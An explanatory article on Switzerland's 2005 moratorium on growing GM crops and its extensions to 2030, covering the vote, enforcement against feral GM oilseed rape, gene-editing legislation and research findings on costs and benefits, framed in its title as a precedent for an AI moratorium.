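# The Swiss moratorium on growing genetically modified crops as a precedent for pausing AI

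## What did Swiss voters decide in 2005, and what does the ban cover?

The Swiss moratorium on genetically modified crops bans growing them commercially anywhere in Switzerland. Voters wrote it into the federal constitution on 27 November 2005 for five years, and parliament has since extended it five times, most recently to the end of 2030. It is relevant to proposals for an AI moratorium (a binding halt on developing or deploying some class of AI systems) because a democracy barred its farmers from using a technology that farmers elsewhere were already using on a large scale, and has kept the ban in place for two decades. Its value as a precedent depends partly on what the Swiss banned and what they would otherwise have grown.

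A genetically modified organism (GMO) is a plant, animal or microbe whose genetic material someone has altered in a way that does not occur through mating or natural recombination. The GM crops on sale in 2005 were mostly transgenic, meaning they carried genes from another species that breeding could not have introduced. Two traits dominated. Herbicide-tolerant crops survive a weedkiller that kills the weeds around them. Glyphosate, for example, blocks an enzyme that plants need to make certain amino acids. Engineers give the crop a bacterial version of the enzyme that glyphosate hardly affects, so the farmer can spray the whole field. Insect-resistant crops carry a gene from the soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis* (Bt) and produce a protein that poisons some of the insects that eat them. Both traits help farmers control weeds or pests but don't change anything a shopper would notice.

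### An initiative against the government's advice

Swiss citizens can force a national vote on a constitutional amendment by collecting 100,000 valid signatures within 18 months. This procedure, called a popular initiative, can change only the constitution, not ordinary federal law. An amendment needs a double majority, of voters across the country and of the cantons (the 26 member states of the federation), so that a few populous cantons cannot amend the constitution without support from smaller ones. Voters accepted 22 of the 192 initiatives put to a vote between 1893 and 2014.

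While the two chambers of parliament were drafting the Gene Technology Act of 2003, the law that governs GMOs in Switzerland, members proposed a moratorium several times and lost each time, as Menzi (2010) recounts in *Denkpause bei Gentechprodukten*. In response, a committee of farmers, environmentalists and consumer advocates launched a moratorium initiative "for food from GM-free agriculture" and filed it in September 2003, five years after voters had rejected a broader initiative. The Federal Council, Switzerland's seven-member government, recommended rejecting it. The Council of States, which represents the cantons, agreed by 32 votes to 7. The National Council, which represents the people, split evenly, and its president broke the tie against the initiative.

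Greens and environmental groups predictably backed the moratorium. Farmers' support was less predictable, and it brought in conservative votes. The right-wing Swiss People's Party and the Christian Democrats both recommended a no at national level, but farm representatives persuaded some of their cantonal sections to depart from that recommendation. Hirter and Linder (2005) count seven such sections in each party in *Analyse der eidgenössischen Volksabstimmung vom 27. Nov. 2005*, the standard post-vote survey; Menzi counts five and six.

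The farmers' reasons were largely commercial. Subsidy cuts were threatening traditional farms, and Daniel Ammann, a spokesman for the coalition, told Reuters that a "GMO-free" label would help farmers stress the quality of Swiss produce, in a report reprinted by the campaigning organisation GRAIN. A yes leaflet in the archive of Swissvotes, a database of Swiss federal votes, cited a 1999 survey in which two thirds of respondents said they would pay up to 10% more for GM-free food, though people may not pay what they tell surveys they would. A farmer who wants a GM-free label can avoid planting GM seed without a ban, but Coleman Brantschen, in a University of Lausanne thesis on the initiative, found that its supporters considered a state prohibition the only credible way to position GM-free products. Actors close to business objected to creating such a market by prohibition.

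The government's main argument was that the moratorium would change nothing. The Gene Technology Act already banned GM farm animals, and anyone who wanted to sow a GM crop faced a long and strict authorisation procedure. The government thought the initiative would only send a bad signal to biotechnology researchers. The news site TerraDaily reported the authorities' estimate that authorisation would take at least five years, and the economics minister, Joseph Deiss, pointed out that no company or researcher had applied. So on the government's account, nobody was likely to harvest a commercial GM crop in Switzerland before the moratorium ran out anyway.

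Industry and many scientists still opposed the initiative, mostly over research. EuropaBio, the European biotechnology association, warned that field trials in the European Union had fallen sharply during the EU's own de facto moratorium, as Times Higher Education (2005) reported. A declaration against the initiative was signed by 171 scientists, compared with 96 on the yes side. Both counts come from the winning campaign's press release, which the anti-GM site GMWatch published as *Background on "spectacular victory" in Switzerland* (2005). The opponents' leaflet, *Gentech-Moratorium NEIN* (2005), also in the Swissvotes archive, called the moratorium dishonest, harmful and superfluous. Its stronger objection was that moratoria postpone problems without solving them, and that the initiative did not specify what anyone should do in the five years. That was a fair reading of the text, which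 set an end date but did not require any work before then.

### The vote and the voters' reasons

The initiative passed with 55.7% of the vote (1,125,835 to 896,482) on a turnout of 42.3%. It was the fifteenth popular initiative ever to succeed, and only the second to carry every canton, after a 1993 proposal to make 1 August a public holiday. Four cantons approved it only narrowly: Aargau (50.3%), Zurich (50.5%), Basel-Landschaft (50.7%) and Basel-Stadt (50.8%), where Syngenta, Novartis and Roche are based. Support was much stronger in the French-speaking cantons and Italian-speaking Ticino, and was highest in Jura, at 75.9%.

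The campaign seems to have shifted few votes. In a poll that GMWatch reprinted in *Swiss likely to approve GM moratorium* (2005), the yes side led by 47% to 36% a month before the vote, which is close to the final split once undecided respondents are excluded. Hirter and Linder, who describe the campaign as rather tepid, found that just over half of voters had decided at least six weeks ahead. Support was almost ten points higher among them than among those who decided later, so the opponents' advertising may have had a modest effect.

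Voters' attitudes to the market economy and their position on the left-right scale predicted the vote better than their attitudes to the environment did. Three in four yes voters gave some form of opposition to genetic engineering as a reason, more often distrust or fear than rejection on principle. More than half said the technology was still too uncertain, and a third said agriculture did not need it. Among no voters, 69% worried about research, and only 6% said genetic engineering was good for agriculture.

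Hirter and Linder also read voters a list of campaign arguments. The table gives the percentage who agreed with each.

| Argument | All voters | Yes voters | No voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| A pause for thought makes sense because many questions are open | 73 | 87 | 55 |
| GM-free farming preserves natural diversity | 77 | 89 | 61 |
| GM food harms health | 43 | 52 | 31 |
| The initiative endangers Switzerland as a research location | 47 | 29 | 68 |
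| Consumers should be free to choose between GM and non-GM products | 87 | 84 | 89 |

Most people who voted against the pause still thought that a pause made sense. Fear for health persuaded barely half of the yes voters, fewer than one might have expected. The last row, on consumer choice, is odd because a ban on domestic production takes some of that choice away. Hirter and Linder suspect that yes voters were thinking of a choice consumers make together by voting.

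Many voters misunderstood the initiative. Some 68% described it as a ban on genetic engineering in general, and only 31% knew that it concerned agriculture. Among no voters, 13% meant to reject genetic engineering itself and should have voted yes. If they had, the yes share would have been around 61%. The result is therefore good evidence that the Swiss broadly distrusted the technology, but weaker evidence that they wanted this narrow measure.

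Swissinfo's *Scepticism and conservatism key to vote* surveyed the next day's press. In a comment that fits these figures well, Lucerne's *Neue Luzerner Zeitung* concluded that anyone who wants to introduce an innovation now has to convince consumers that it has real advantages for them.

### What is banned and what is not

The initiative added a transitional provision to Article 120 of the constitution, which deals with gene technology outside the human field. The provision required Swiss agriculture to stay free of genetic engineering for five years and banned importing or marketing GM plants, seed or animals intended for agricultural use. The ban on animals duplicated a permanent one in the Gene Technology Act. Since its first extension, the moratorium has also been part of that act, so parliament can extend it without a new constitutional vote.

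Under the ban, researchers may still run field trials with a permit, and companies may still import and sell authorised GM food and animal feed. The Bundesblatt's *Gesuch um Bewilligung eines Freisetzungsversuchs mit gentechnisch verändertem Weizen* (2024), a notice in the federal gazette, describes a recent trial application. Agroscope, the federal agricultural research centre, asked to plant wheat at its protected site at Reckenholz. It had treated the wheat to activate mobile stretches of the plant's own DNA and wanted to select disease-resistant lines.

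Switzerland has authorised only one GM soya strain and three GM maize strains for import, according to *Marketing of genetically modified organisms*, a page that the federal biosafety committee (SECB) last updated in December 2025. Food may also contain accidental traces of unauthorised GMOs, up to 0.5% of an ingredient, if another country has approved the GMO and it poses no risk.

Actual imports are smaller still. Schoenenberger and D'Andrea (2012), in *Surveying the occurrence of subspontaneous glyphosate-tolerant genetically engineered Brassica napus L. (Brassicaceae)*, cite the Federal Office for Agriculture as saying that no GM feed had entered the country since 2008. A later literature review, *A Review of the Unintentional Release of Feral Genetically Modified Rapeseed*, repeats the point for GM crops in general, though it seems to rely on the same material. The moratorium leaves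 such imports legal, so it cannot explain their absence, and Swiss buyers have evidently not wanted them.

### How well the ban holds

The Federal Office for the Environment (FOEN) runs the system for monitoring GMOs in the environment, and the cantons order control measures when GMOs turn up where they should not, according to FOEN's *Monitoring of genetically modified organisms in the environment*. Three reference laboratories do the testing, according to a factsheet by the campaign group gentechfrei.ch (2025): the metrology institute METAS checks food, Agroscope checks feed and seed, and the cantonal laboratory of Basel-Stadt checks environmental samples.

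No farmer has grown a commercial GM crop in Switzerland, but GM oilseed rape (canola) has grown wild along railway tracks there. Its small seeds spill easily in transport and can survive in the soil for years. Schoenenberger and D'Andrea visited 79 railway areas in Switzerland and Liechtenstein in 2011 and 2012 and found feral oilseed rape, grown from spilled seed, in 58 of them. They tested 2,403 plants with strips that detect the protein behind glyphosate tolerance. Fifty tested positive, at Lugano station in the south and three sites around Basel. At three of these four sites, about nine in ten plants were transgenic, probably because the railways spray their tracks with glyphosate, which kills ordinary oilseed rape but spares the GM plants. A single transgenic seed could therefore start a population. *Detection of feral GT73 transgenic oilseed rape (Brassica napus) along railway lines*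 (Hecht, Oehen and colleagues, 2014) reports a search of the routes to oilseed factories that found more GM plants, 22 in Ticino and 159 in the Basel region.

The Basel laboratory then sampled the two worst sites, the Rhine port and the St. Johann freight station, every month in 2013. Schulze, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2014) report in *Unexpected Diversity of Feral Genetically Modified Oilseed Rape (Brassica napus L.)* that 106 of 2,291 oilseed rape plants at the port and 64 of 279 at the station were GT73, a glyphosate-tolerant type from Monsanto. Another 22 port samples carried a gene for resistance to a different herbicide, glufosinate. Two non-GM plants had produced seeds with GT73 genes picked up through pollen, and one of these plants was 200 metres from the nearest GT73 plant the team had found. The team found no transgenes in related wild species.

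Switzerland imports no GM oilseed rape, but the seed probably arrived as an impurity in imported wheat. The plants clustered where ships unload, and the port's main farm import is wheat, about a fifth of which was Canadian at the time. More than 90% of Canadian oilseed rape is GM, and Canadian farmers often sow cereals in the same fields the year after. Schulze, Brodmann and colleagues (2015), in *Low level impurities in imported wheat are a likely source*, sifted the waste from cleaning Canadian wheat at two Swiss mills and found the same GM types at both, in seed that still germinated. At their estimate of 0.005% oilseed rape, the 247,000 tonnes of Canadian wheat that Switzerland imported from 2010 to 2012 would have contained about 12 tonnes of oilseed rape seed. Wheat shipments were not routinely tested for GM material because nobody was growing GM wheat anywhere.

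A recent literature review, *Gene Flow and Hybridization Potential Between GM/NGT Crops and Conventional Varieties*, cites evidence from the 2010s that feral herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape is unlikely to become invasive and may not need routine management. Swiss law nevertheless requires the removal of unauthorised GM plants, and Schoenenberger and D'Andrea recommended at least ten years of monitoring and eradication at every site. In 2014, Schulze and colleagues thought persistent weeding could eradicate the plants at St. Johann, where seed cargo no longer passes through. But the port still receives grain, and Hamburger's *Vollzugstätigkeiten nach Freisetzungsverordnung und Koordinationstätigkeiten zur Eindämmung von invasiven Neobiota 2025*, an account of the cantonal laboratory's work that year, still lists checks on the measures against GM oilseed rape among the laboratory's duties.

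## Why has a five-year ban been extended to 2030?

The ban that voters wrote into the constitution was due to end on 27 November 2010. Parliament's reasons for extending it have changed. The first extension gave researchers time to finish a study, and the next two protected a selling point for Swiss farmers. The last two put off a decision about gene editing, which changes an organism's own DNA at a chosen place, often without adding foreign genes.

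### The five extensions

The dates and reasons below come mostly from two documents written for parliament: the Federal Council's *Message concernant la modification de la loi sur le génie génétique* (2021) and a report by the National Council's science and education committee, *Prolongation du moratoire en vigueur sur le génie génétique* (2024).

| Parliament's decision | Ban extended to | Main reason given |
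|---|---|---|
| March 2010 | November 2013 | A national research programme needed time to finish |
| March 2013 | 2017 | The public rejected GMOs, and GM-free farming was a mark of quality |
| June 2017 | End of 2021 | The same reasons as in 2013 |
| March 2022 | End of 2025 | The government needed time to work out how to regulate gene editing |
| 2025 | End of 2030 | The gene-editing law was late |

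Soon after the 2005 vote, the government launched a research programme on the benefits and risks of GM plants. Its final report was not due until mid-2012, well after the ban would have ended. The environment ministry, DETEC, explained in *Extension of moratorium "For GMO-free agriculture"* (2008) that the government wanted the researchers to finish "without political pressure". When the Federal Council sent parliament the bill to extend the ban, it said in *GMO-free agriculture* (2009) that three more years should "win time" for the science.

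That reason for waiting would lapse once the researchers reported. Their findings on safety were reassuring, but parliament extended the ban again in 2013, this time as part of a farm policy package. Its reasons were now public rejection of GMOs and the value of a GM-free Switzerland as a sign of quality. Neither reason depends on GM crops being dangerous, so safety research could not have answered them.

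The law in force from 2014 to 2017 also required the government to draft rules for the period after the ban. The government proposed zones where farmers could grow GM crops, and rules for keeping GM and non-GM harvests apart. In 2017 parliament rejected the zones, extended the ban by four years and deleted the instruction to draft rules. From then until 2022 the law set an end date for the moratorium but required no work during it, which is what opponents of the original initiative had complained about in 2005.

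The ban expired on 31 December 2021, while the two chambers of parliament were still settling their differences over gene editing. They passed the fourth extension on 18 March 2022 and backdated it to 1 January.

For the fifth extension, the National Council's committee proposed only two years, to the end of 2027. It did not hold a public consultation, partly because it already knew everyone's position, and it approved its bill by 24 votes to none with one abstention. The Federal Council, in *Prolongation du moratoire actuel sur le génie génétique* (2025), replied that two years might be too short for parliament to pass the law on gene editing. It suggested five years, partly to avoid the burden of another extension. Parliament agreed to five years in 2025, the National Council by 153 votes to 42 and the Council of States without opposition.

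### From the constitution to an ordinary law

Voters approved only the first five years of a ban that will last 25. The constitutional provision they passed expired as planned in 2010, and the ban has since rested on Article 37a of the Gene Technology Act, which Parliament worded differently. Article 37a bars the authorities from approving GM plants, seed or animals for use in farming, horticulture or forestry, whereas the original provision barred farmers from growing GM plants. The effect is the same, because nobody may sell GM seed without approval.

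The move did change who has to force a vote. In 2005 the ban's supporters had to launch an initiative and win a double majority. An extension needs only a majority in each chamber of parliament. Opponents who want to challenge it must then seek an optional referendum, a national vote on a law held if 50,000 citizens demand it within 100 days. They could have demanded one after each extension, but the Swiss have not voted on the moratorium since 2005.

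This silence is only weak evidence of public consent. To win a referendum, opponents would have had to fund a national campaign for crops that no company had applied to sell in Switzerland when the ban began, and most of them probably preferred to spend their money on other things.

Once the ban had moved into ordinary law, its expiry date also helped parliament keep it. The National Council's committee argued that the extension it proposed was constitutional because it lasted only two years and covered only plants and animals used in farming, horticulture and forestry. A permanent ban in the same act would be harder to defend on those grounds.

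### Why extending has been easier than deciding

When the ban has neared its expiry date, parliament has mostly extended it rather than decide whether to allow GM crops. If parliament did nothing, the ban would lapse and the authorities would have to consider applications for GM crops, without the detailed coexistence rules that parliament turned down in 2017. Members who are unsure about GM crops can avoid that outcome by voting for a few more years, without claiming that the crops are unsafe. Missing the deadline has not ended the ban either, because parliament has backdated an extension. The Federal Council pointed out in its 2025 opinion that parliament could do this again, by up to a year.

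The farmers' commercial interest explains more, especially for 2013 and 2017. When the government consulted on the fourth extension in the winter of 2020–21, 119 of the 274 invited organisations and authorities responded. Of the participants, 80% supported the extension and 11% opposed it. All 25 cantons that replied were in favour, as were most farm organisations, food producers, retailers and consumer associations. These figures show that the people who grow and sell Swiss food mostly wanted to keep the ban, though the consultation did not measure public opinion.

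The United States and Canada have objected that the latest extension is protectionist and breaks World Trade Organization (WTO) rules. They have a point about the motive, since parliament openly defended the ban as a mark of quality for Swiss farming. But the ban doesn't keep out foreign harvests, only foreign seed, so it does little to shield Swiss farmers from cheaper GM food. According to the Federal Council, nobody can say definitively whether the moratorium complies with WTO law. In 2006, a WTO panel found two violations in the EU's former moratorium, though that one applied to GMOs as a whole.

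Party support has widened since the original vote. In the 2020–21 consultation, two former opponents, the Swiss People's Party and the Centre (successor to the Christian Democrats), backed the extension, as did the Social Democrats and the Greens. Among the parties that responded, only the Liberals (FDP) opposed it outright, while the Green Liberals wanted to keep the ban for older kinds of GM crop but exempt gene editing. One plausible explanation is that the ban created some of its own support. It was a new restriction on farmers and seed companies in 2005, but by 2021 farmers and retailers had spent 15 years selling Swiss produce as GM-free, and ending the ban would have disrupted them.

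Scientists put up less resistance than they had in 2005. The federal biosafety committee and Agroscope opposed the fourth extension, but the Swiss Academies of Sciences, the national research funder and the universities took no explicit position, saying the decision did not rest on scientific criteria. They were probably right, but their silence left business associations to make most of the case against the ban.

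Politicians most often cite public opinion to explain the extensions, but the evidence for this explanation is surprisingly thin. In its 2021 message to parliament, the Federal Council said that the public's perception of the risks of GM products had not changed since 2016. It cited a 2015 survey, which is too old to show this, and 2019 results from Smartvote, a website that matches voters with election candidates and is not an opinion poll. Most Swiss may well still distrust GM food, as most did in 2005, but the government was not tracking their views closely. And people who say in a survey that they dislike GM food may not care much whether the ban continues.

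The best explanation for the last two extensions is that delay was the only thing most parties could agree on. The government said fairly directly in 2021 that there was still no political consensus on whether to end the moratorium and adopt lasting rules for growing GM crops. About half of the participants in the consultation wanted the open questions settled during the extension. People who wanted to lift restrictions on gene editing and people who wanted to ban it permanently could both vote for more time, as long as each side expected to do better later.

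### How gene editing strained the ban

When voters approved the moratorium, most GM crops were transgenic, meaning they contained DNA from another species. In 2012 researchers showed that they could reprogram CRISPR/Cas9, a bacterial defence system, to cut DNA at a chosen place. Breeders can use it to switch off a gene or change a few letters of a plant's DNA, for example to make the plant more resistant to a fungus or drought. The resulting plant often contains no DNA from another species.

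Swiss law nevertheless counts such a plant as a GMO, because the change did not arise through mating or natural recombination. The Federal Council took this view in 2018, declined in 2020 to exempt gene editing, and confirmed its position in 2023 after obtaining two independent legal opinions. The law does, however, exempt an older technique, mutagenesis, in which breeders expose plants to radiation or chemicals and keep the useful mutations. Mutagenesis is exempt because it had a long record of safe use when the rule was written. It is a little odd that the moratorium covers a breeder who makes a single chosen change but not one who causes many random mutations.

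Gene editing also makes the ban harder to enforce. A transgenic plant carries a recognisable foreign gene that laboratories can detect with 99.9% reliability, according to the Federal Council's message. A small edit can look exactly like a natural mutation, so the usual tests cannot show how it arose. Switzerland depends heavily on seed varieties bred abroad, and under an agreement with the EU, each side recognises the other's non-GM varieties. If the two sides define "non-GM" differently, Swiss authorities may have to reject seed that they cannot distinguish from ordinary seed.

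In 2022 parliament kept gene-edited plants under the moratorium but ordered the government to draft a separate approval route for some of them by mid-2024. The ETH Board, in *Gene Technology Act*, described this as opening the door "a crack". Eligible plants had to contain no transgenic material and offer added value for farming, the environment or consumers compared with usual breeding methods. The checks also had to depend on the risk a plant might pose.

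The government missed the deadline. In 2023 it postponed the bill to mid-2025, mainly to study rules the European Commission had just proposed and to avoid trade barriers. In September 2024 it decided to write a new act instead of amending the old one, which pushed the date to early 2026. The business federation economiesuisse complained that the government had not carried out a clear order from parliament. The government had some reason to wait for the EU, Switzerland's main trading partner, but the delay led directly to the fifth extension.

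### The 2025 draft law and its critics

The government opened a consultation on its draft in April 2025. FOEN sets out the details in its explanatory report, *Loi fédérale sur les végétaux issus des nouvelles technologies de sélection* (2025). The draft applies to targeted changes in a plant's own DNA and to the targeted insertion of genes from the same species. It offers two routes to approval:

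- If the authorities have already assessed a comparable plant with a comparable change and found it safe, the new plant needs no environmental risk assessment.
- Otherwise, the applicant has to provide a full assessment of the risks to people, animals, the environment and biodiversity.

On either route, the applicant must use data from field trials to prove that the plant has added value. FOEN's version of this test seems easier to pass than the one parliament asked for. Parliament wanted added value compared with usual breeding methods, but the draft compares the edited plant with the same plant before editing. An applicant with a disease-resistant apple would only have to show that it does better than the original apple, even if ordinary breeding could have produced one just as good. Requiring added value is still unusual, since regulators more often ask whether a product is safe than whether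 it is useful.

Sellers would have to label edited plants and products containing them, and firms would have to document their use along the whole supply chain. The government would set a minimum distance from conventional fields for each species. Environmental organisations could challenge an approval, and neighbouring farmers could object to a field trial. The draft would renew the moratorium for another five years, but only for transgenic plants.

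The groups that had supported the moratorium did not agree on this offer. The campaign group Schweizer Allianz Gentechfrei rejected it in *Neues Gentechnik-Spezialgesetz hebelt Vorsorgeprinzip aus und führt Konsument:innen in die Irre* (2025), arguing that the draft undermined the precautionary principle, left gaps in the risk checks and endangered GM-free production. It wanted gene editing to stay under the existing act. The organic farmers' association Bio Suisse (2025) was less opposed. Organic rules forbid GMOs, so its members would gain nothing from edited crops and could lose from contamination, but it proposed introducing the crops in stages and analysing costs and benefits along the way.

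The main farmers' union, SBV (2025), wanted a practical approval route with proportionate effort, and argued that the law should treat the new techniques as an opportunity and not only as a risk. Farmers' interest in a GM-free label had helped to justify two extensions of the ban. If they come to think that edited crops would help them more than the label does, the moratorium will lose its most influential supporters, at least on gene editing.

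From the other side, the industry association scienceindustries, in *New breeding methods* (2026), called the Swiss rules the most restrictive in Europe and said that the draft would in effect rule out growing or importing edited plants. It also said that a broad majority in the consultation wanted closer alignment with the EU. The association has an interest in reading the responses that way, but others wanted alignment too. The small rural canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, for example, said in its consultation response, *Bundesgesetz über Pflanzen aus neuen Züchtungstechnologien* (2025), that it preferred rules based on the European Commission's proposal.

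### The failed initiative and the EU's new rules

Opponents of gene editing tried to add a definition of GMOs to the constitution through a popular initiative. According to the signature sheet of the Lebensmittelschutz-Initiative (2025), the definition would have expressly included organisms made with new genomic techniques. Parliament could then not have changed it by ordinary law. Organisers filed the initiative on 27 February 2026 with a claimed 137,000 signatures, and the Alliance suisse pour une agriculture sans génie génétique celebrated it as a clear message from the Swiss population in *Initiative « Pour des aliments sans OGM » déposée le 27 février 2026* (2026).

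In June the Federal Chancellery declared that the initiative had failed. It counted about 98,000 signatures that local authorities had certified as coming from registered voters, but found only 96,200 of them valid, according to Swissinfo's *Legal complaint after Swiss food safety initiative fails* (2026). The organisers alleged that at least 5,000 certified signatures had gone missing during the official recount, as reported in Swissinfo's *Initiative against GMOs files complaint over 'missing signatures'* (2026). They filed a criminal complaint and went to the Federal Supreme Court.

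The alleged loss would explain only a small part of the gap between 137,000 and 98,000. But the initiative was 3,800 signatures short, so another 5,000 would have been enough if nearly all of them were valid. The failure is therefore weak evidence of how a national vote would have gone. Unless the court intervenes, opponents will have to start collecting again or wait to challenge the new law by referendum, which takes half as many signatures but allows only 100 days to collect them.

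Meanwhile the EU finished its own reform. Its member states adopted their position on 21 April 2026 (Council of the European Union, *Abstimmungsergebnis*, 2026), and the European Parliament gave final approval on 17 June. According to the *Kurz Notiert* column of Gen-ethischer Informationsdienst, a German magazine critical of genetic engineering, plants with up to 20 intended changes to their DNA will count as equivalent to conventionally bred ones. Developers will not have to put them through the environmental and health checks for GMOs or supply a method for detecting them, and food made from them will need no label. The rules entered into force on 16 July 2026 and apply from 17 July 2028.

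As a result, the Swiss draft, which the government wrote partly to avoid trade barriers with the EU, is now much stricter than EU law. On the day of the European Parliament's vote, scienceindustries was still calling on the Federal Council to revise the bill into a workable proposal, although the government had promised to send it to parliament by the end of March. A package of agreements that Switzerland has negotiated with the EU could add to the pressure. According to a conference report by the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW, 2026), the package would widen their existing farm agreement, which already covers seed, into a common food safety area. The effect on the moratorium would depend on whether the two sides exempt GMOs.

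The EU's rules will start to apply almost two and a half years before the moratorium is due to expire. During that time, edited crops could enter Swiss supply chains from the EU without a label, even though Swiss law requires both approval and labelling. The Swiss could still refuse to approve edited seed for planting. But if a foreign breeder did not disclose an edit, inspectors would often have no practical way to find it.

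## What has Switzerland given up, and what has it gained?

Swiss farmers have probably lost very little income to the moratorium. Most of the evidence comes from National Research Programme 59 (NFP 59 in German), the study that parliament was waiting for when it first extended the ban. The programme found no sign that GM crops were more dangerous than other crops, and little sign that Swiss farmers would have earned much from them.

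### What the research programme found

The NFP 59 research programme had a budget of 12 million francs and funded 30 projects between 2007 and 2011, according to the Swiss National Science Foundation's *Benefits and Risks of the Deliberate Release of Genetically Modified Plants*. Nineteen projects on plants and the environment received 6.7 million francs, and nine on politics, society and economics received 2.2 million, according to the programme's final report, *Nutzen und Risiken der Freisetzung gentechnisch veränderter Pflanzen* (2012).

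Eleven projects looked for environmental harm, most of them as part of one large experiment. Researchers planted wheat with an extra gene against powdery mildew, a fungal disease, in guarded fields at Reckenholz near Zurich and Pully near Lausanne. They compared its effects on soil, root fungi and insects with those of ordinary wheat. None of the eleven projects found a risk from genetic engineering itself, which agrees with the more than 1,000 foreign studies the programme reviewed. GM crops abroad had caused problems, such as resistant pests and weeds that spread after farmers overused a herbicide, but conventional crops can cause the same problems. The programme ran no health experiments because long-term ones would not have fitted its schedule. Instead, its reviewers read over a hundred papers on health and found no evidence of harm.

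NFP 59's *Grüne Gentechnik in der Schweiz*, a brochure for the general public, reports that half of the GM wheat plants examined outdoors had unwanted traits. They grew poorly, their leaves yellowed, and their flowers stayed open longer, which let in ergot, a poisonous fungus. None of these problems had appeared in the greenhouse. Conventional breeding also produces such plants, and breeders discard them, but the result is a good argument for testing GM plants in the field before anyone sells them.

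The final report came out on 28 August 2012. About half of parliament's members apparently made up their minds without the results, since 122 of the 246 had signed a motion to extend the ban again six months earlier, according to EKAH, the federal ethics committee on non-human biotechnology.

Supporters of the ban then used the findings on profit. In Swissinfo's *Farmers say Switzerland isn’t ready for GM plants*, Bernard Nicod of the Swiss Farmers' Association said that GM crops did not yet make economic sense for Swiss farms, and asked for the ban to be extended to 2017. He also said, wrongly, that the programme had ignored the cost of keeping GM and non-GM crops apart; the final report prices nine measures. Opponents of the ban relied on the safety findings and on a survey in which over 80% of respondents wanted to be free to choose. Urs Klemm of the Konsumentenforum, a consumer group,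 argued in the brochure that the market, not politicians, should decide whether the technology was useful. Josianne Walpen of a rival group, the SKS, answered that independent long-term health studies were still missing. Hänggi (2012) reported in *Die Wissenschaft hat gesprochen* that scientists also disagreed about an extension.

Low profits are a weak argument for a ban, though, because farmers do not need a law to stop them buying seed that loses them money. If GM crops were unprofitable everywhere in Switzerland, the ban would cost nothing but would also achieve nothing.

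### Would GM crops have paid?

Nobody had grown GM crops commercially in Switzerland, so the programme's economists had to use models. One team, at Agroscope, assumed that GM varieties would yield 5% more, that their seed would cost 30% more, and that buyers would pay the same price for the harvest. It also included coexistence costs, which are the costs of growing GM and non-GM crops separately, such as buffer strips, machinery cleaning and liability insurance. The table, calculated from the figures in NFP 59's final report, shows how each item would change a maize grower's yearly profit.

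| Change compared with conventional maize (francs per hectare) | Insect-resistant | Herbicide-tolerant |
|---|---|---|
| Higher yield | +193 | +193 |
| Dearer seed | −88 | −88 |
| Fertiliser and other direct costs | −45 | −45 |
| Crop protection | +115 | −22 |
| Labour and machinery | +13 | +391 |
| Other overheads | 0 | +3 |
| Coexistence measures | −274 | −274 |
| **Change in profit** | **−86** | **+158** |

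In the model, herbicide-tolerant maize is more profitable almost entirely because the farmer stops ploughing. Ploughing buries weeds, so a farmer who sows into unploughed soil needs another way to control them, such as spraying a broad herbicide that the crop survives. Without the savings on labour and machinery, the gain of 158 francs would become a loss of 233.

Insect-resistant (Bt) maize would be of limited use in Switzerland because it protects against the European corn borer, which is a serious pest only in some regions and years. In *Economic value of Bt maize is relative*, Wolf and Albisser Vögeli (2009) found yield gains of up to 15% in EU countries that grew the crop, but only where infestation was severe.

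Coexistence costs for maize come to 274 francs per hectare. That is low as a share of total costs (about 5%), as the final report says, but it equals two thirds of the profit on a hectare of conventional maize (401 francs). Without that cost, even insect-resistant maize would be financially worth growing. For wheat, the estimates ranged from 93 to 899 francs, depending on farm size and how strict the rules were.

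Among the other crops, herbicide-tolerant oilseed rape and sugar beet were profitable in this model, but fungus-resistant wheat lost money. A second team left out coexistence costs but assumed smaller savings. It reached the same conclusions about maize, oilseed rape and wheat but found that GM sugar beet would lower profits. NFP 59 warned that small changes in the assumptions could turn a clear gain into a clear loss.

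### An estimate of the income forgone

The programme gave no national total, because its models covered single farms and one sample region, but a rough estimate shows the scale. If Switzerland grows 100,000 hectares of maize, oilseed rape and sugar beet, and every grower switches to a herbicide-tolerant variety and gains the 158 francs per hectare modelled for maize, the yearly gain would be 15.8 million francs. That would be 0.16% of farm output if Swiss farms produce 10 billion francs' worth of goods a year. The area and output figures are round assumptions, not official statistics.

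| Assumption changed | Farm income forgone per year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8 million francs | 0.16% |
| Farmers switch on only 30% of the area | 4.7 million francs | 0.05% |
| Coexistence costs nothing | 43.2 million francs | 0.43% |
| Coexistence costs 899 francs per hectare, the worst case for wheat | None, as GM crops lose money | 0% |
| Farmers save nothing on labour and machinery | None, as GM crops lose money | 0% |

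The 30% is about the share of farmers who could imagine growing GM crops in a survey of 61 farmers in the canton of Zurich, a sample that was not representative. The figures in all the rows depend on shoppers accepting the harvest at the normal price and on growers keeping their direct payments, the subsidies for farmers who meet environmental standards. The direct payments matter more. The general payments alone came to 1,680 francs per hectare, more than ten times the gain from GM maize, so few farmers would plant GM crops if they lost the subsidy by doing so.

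Even the highest figure is small compared with public spending on Swiss farming, which the government planned at 13.7 billion francs for 2014 to 2017, or about 3.4 billion a year. It would still be small unless the area were several times larger than assumed here.

The estimate leaves out the environment, where the loss could be more serious. Swiss farmers spray about 2,000 tonnes of pesticides a year. In a study of four rivers in Aargau and Lucerne, about 80% of water samples exceeded the legal limit. Disease-resistant crops could reduce spraying, but herbicide-tolerant ones, which account for all the income in the estimate, depend on it.

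### What is a GM-free label worth?

Nicod feared that Swiss produce would "disappear into the crowd" if farmers started growing GM crops, but he did not estimate how much its reputation was worth. On the assumptions above, farmers would recover everything they had given up if being GM-free raised the average price of Swiss farm goods by only 0.16%.

Many shoppers do seem to care whether their food is genetically modified. Researchers in the programme set up market stalls that sold bread made with GM, conventional and organic maize. About 20% of customers bought the GM bread, and more did when it was cheaper. The other 80% may have preferred organic bread for reasons unrelated to genetic modification, so the result is only a rough guide to what a GM-free label is worth. When shoppers pay extra for that label, much of the farmers' gain is a cost to shoppers.

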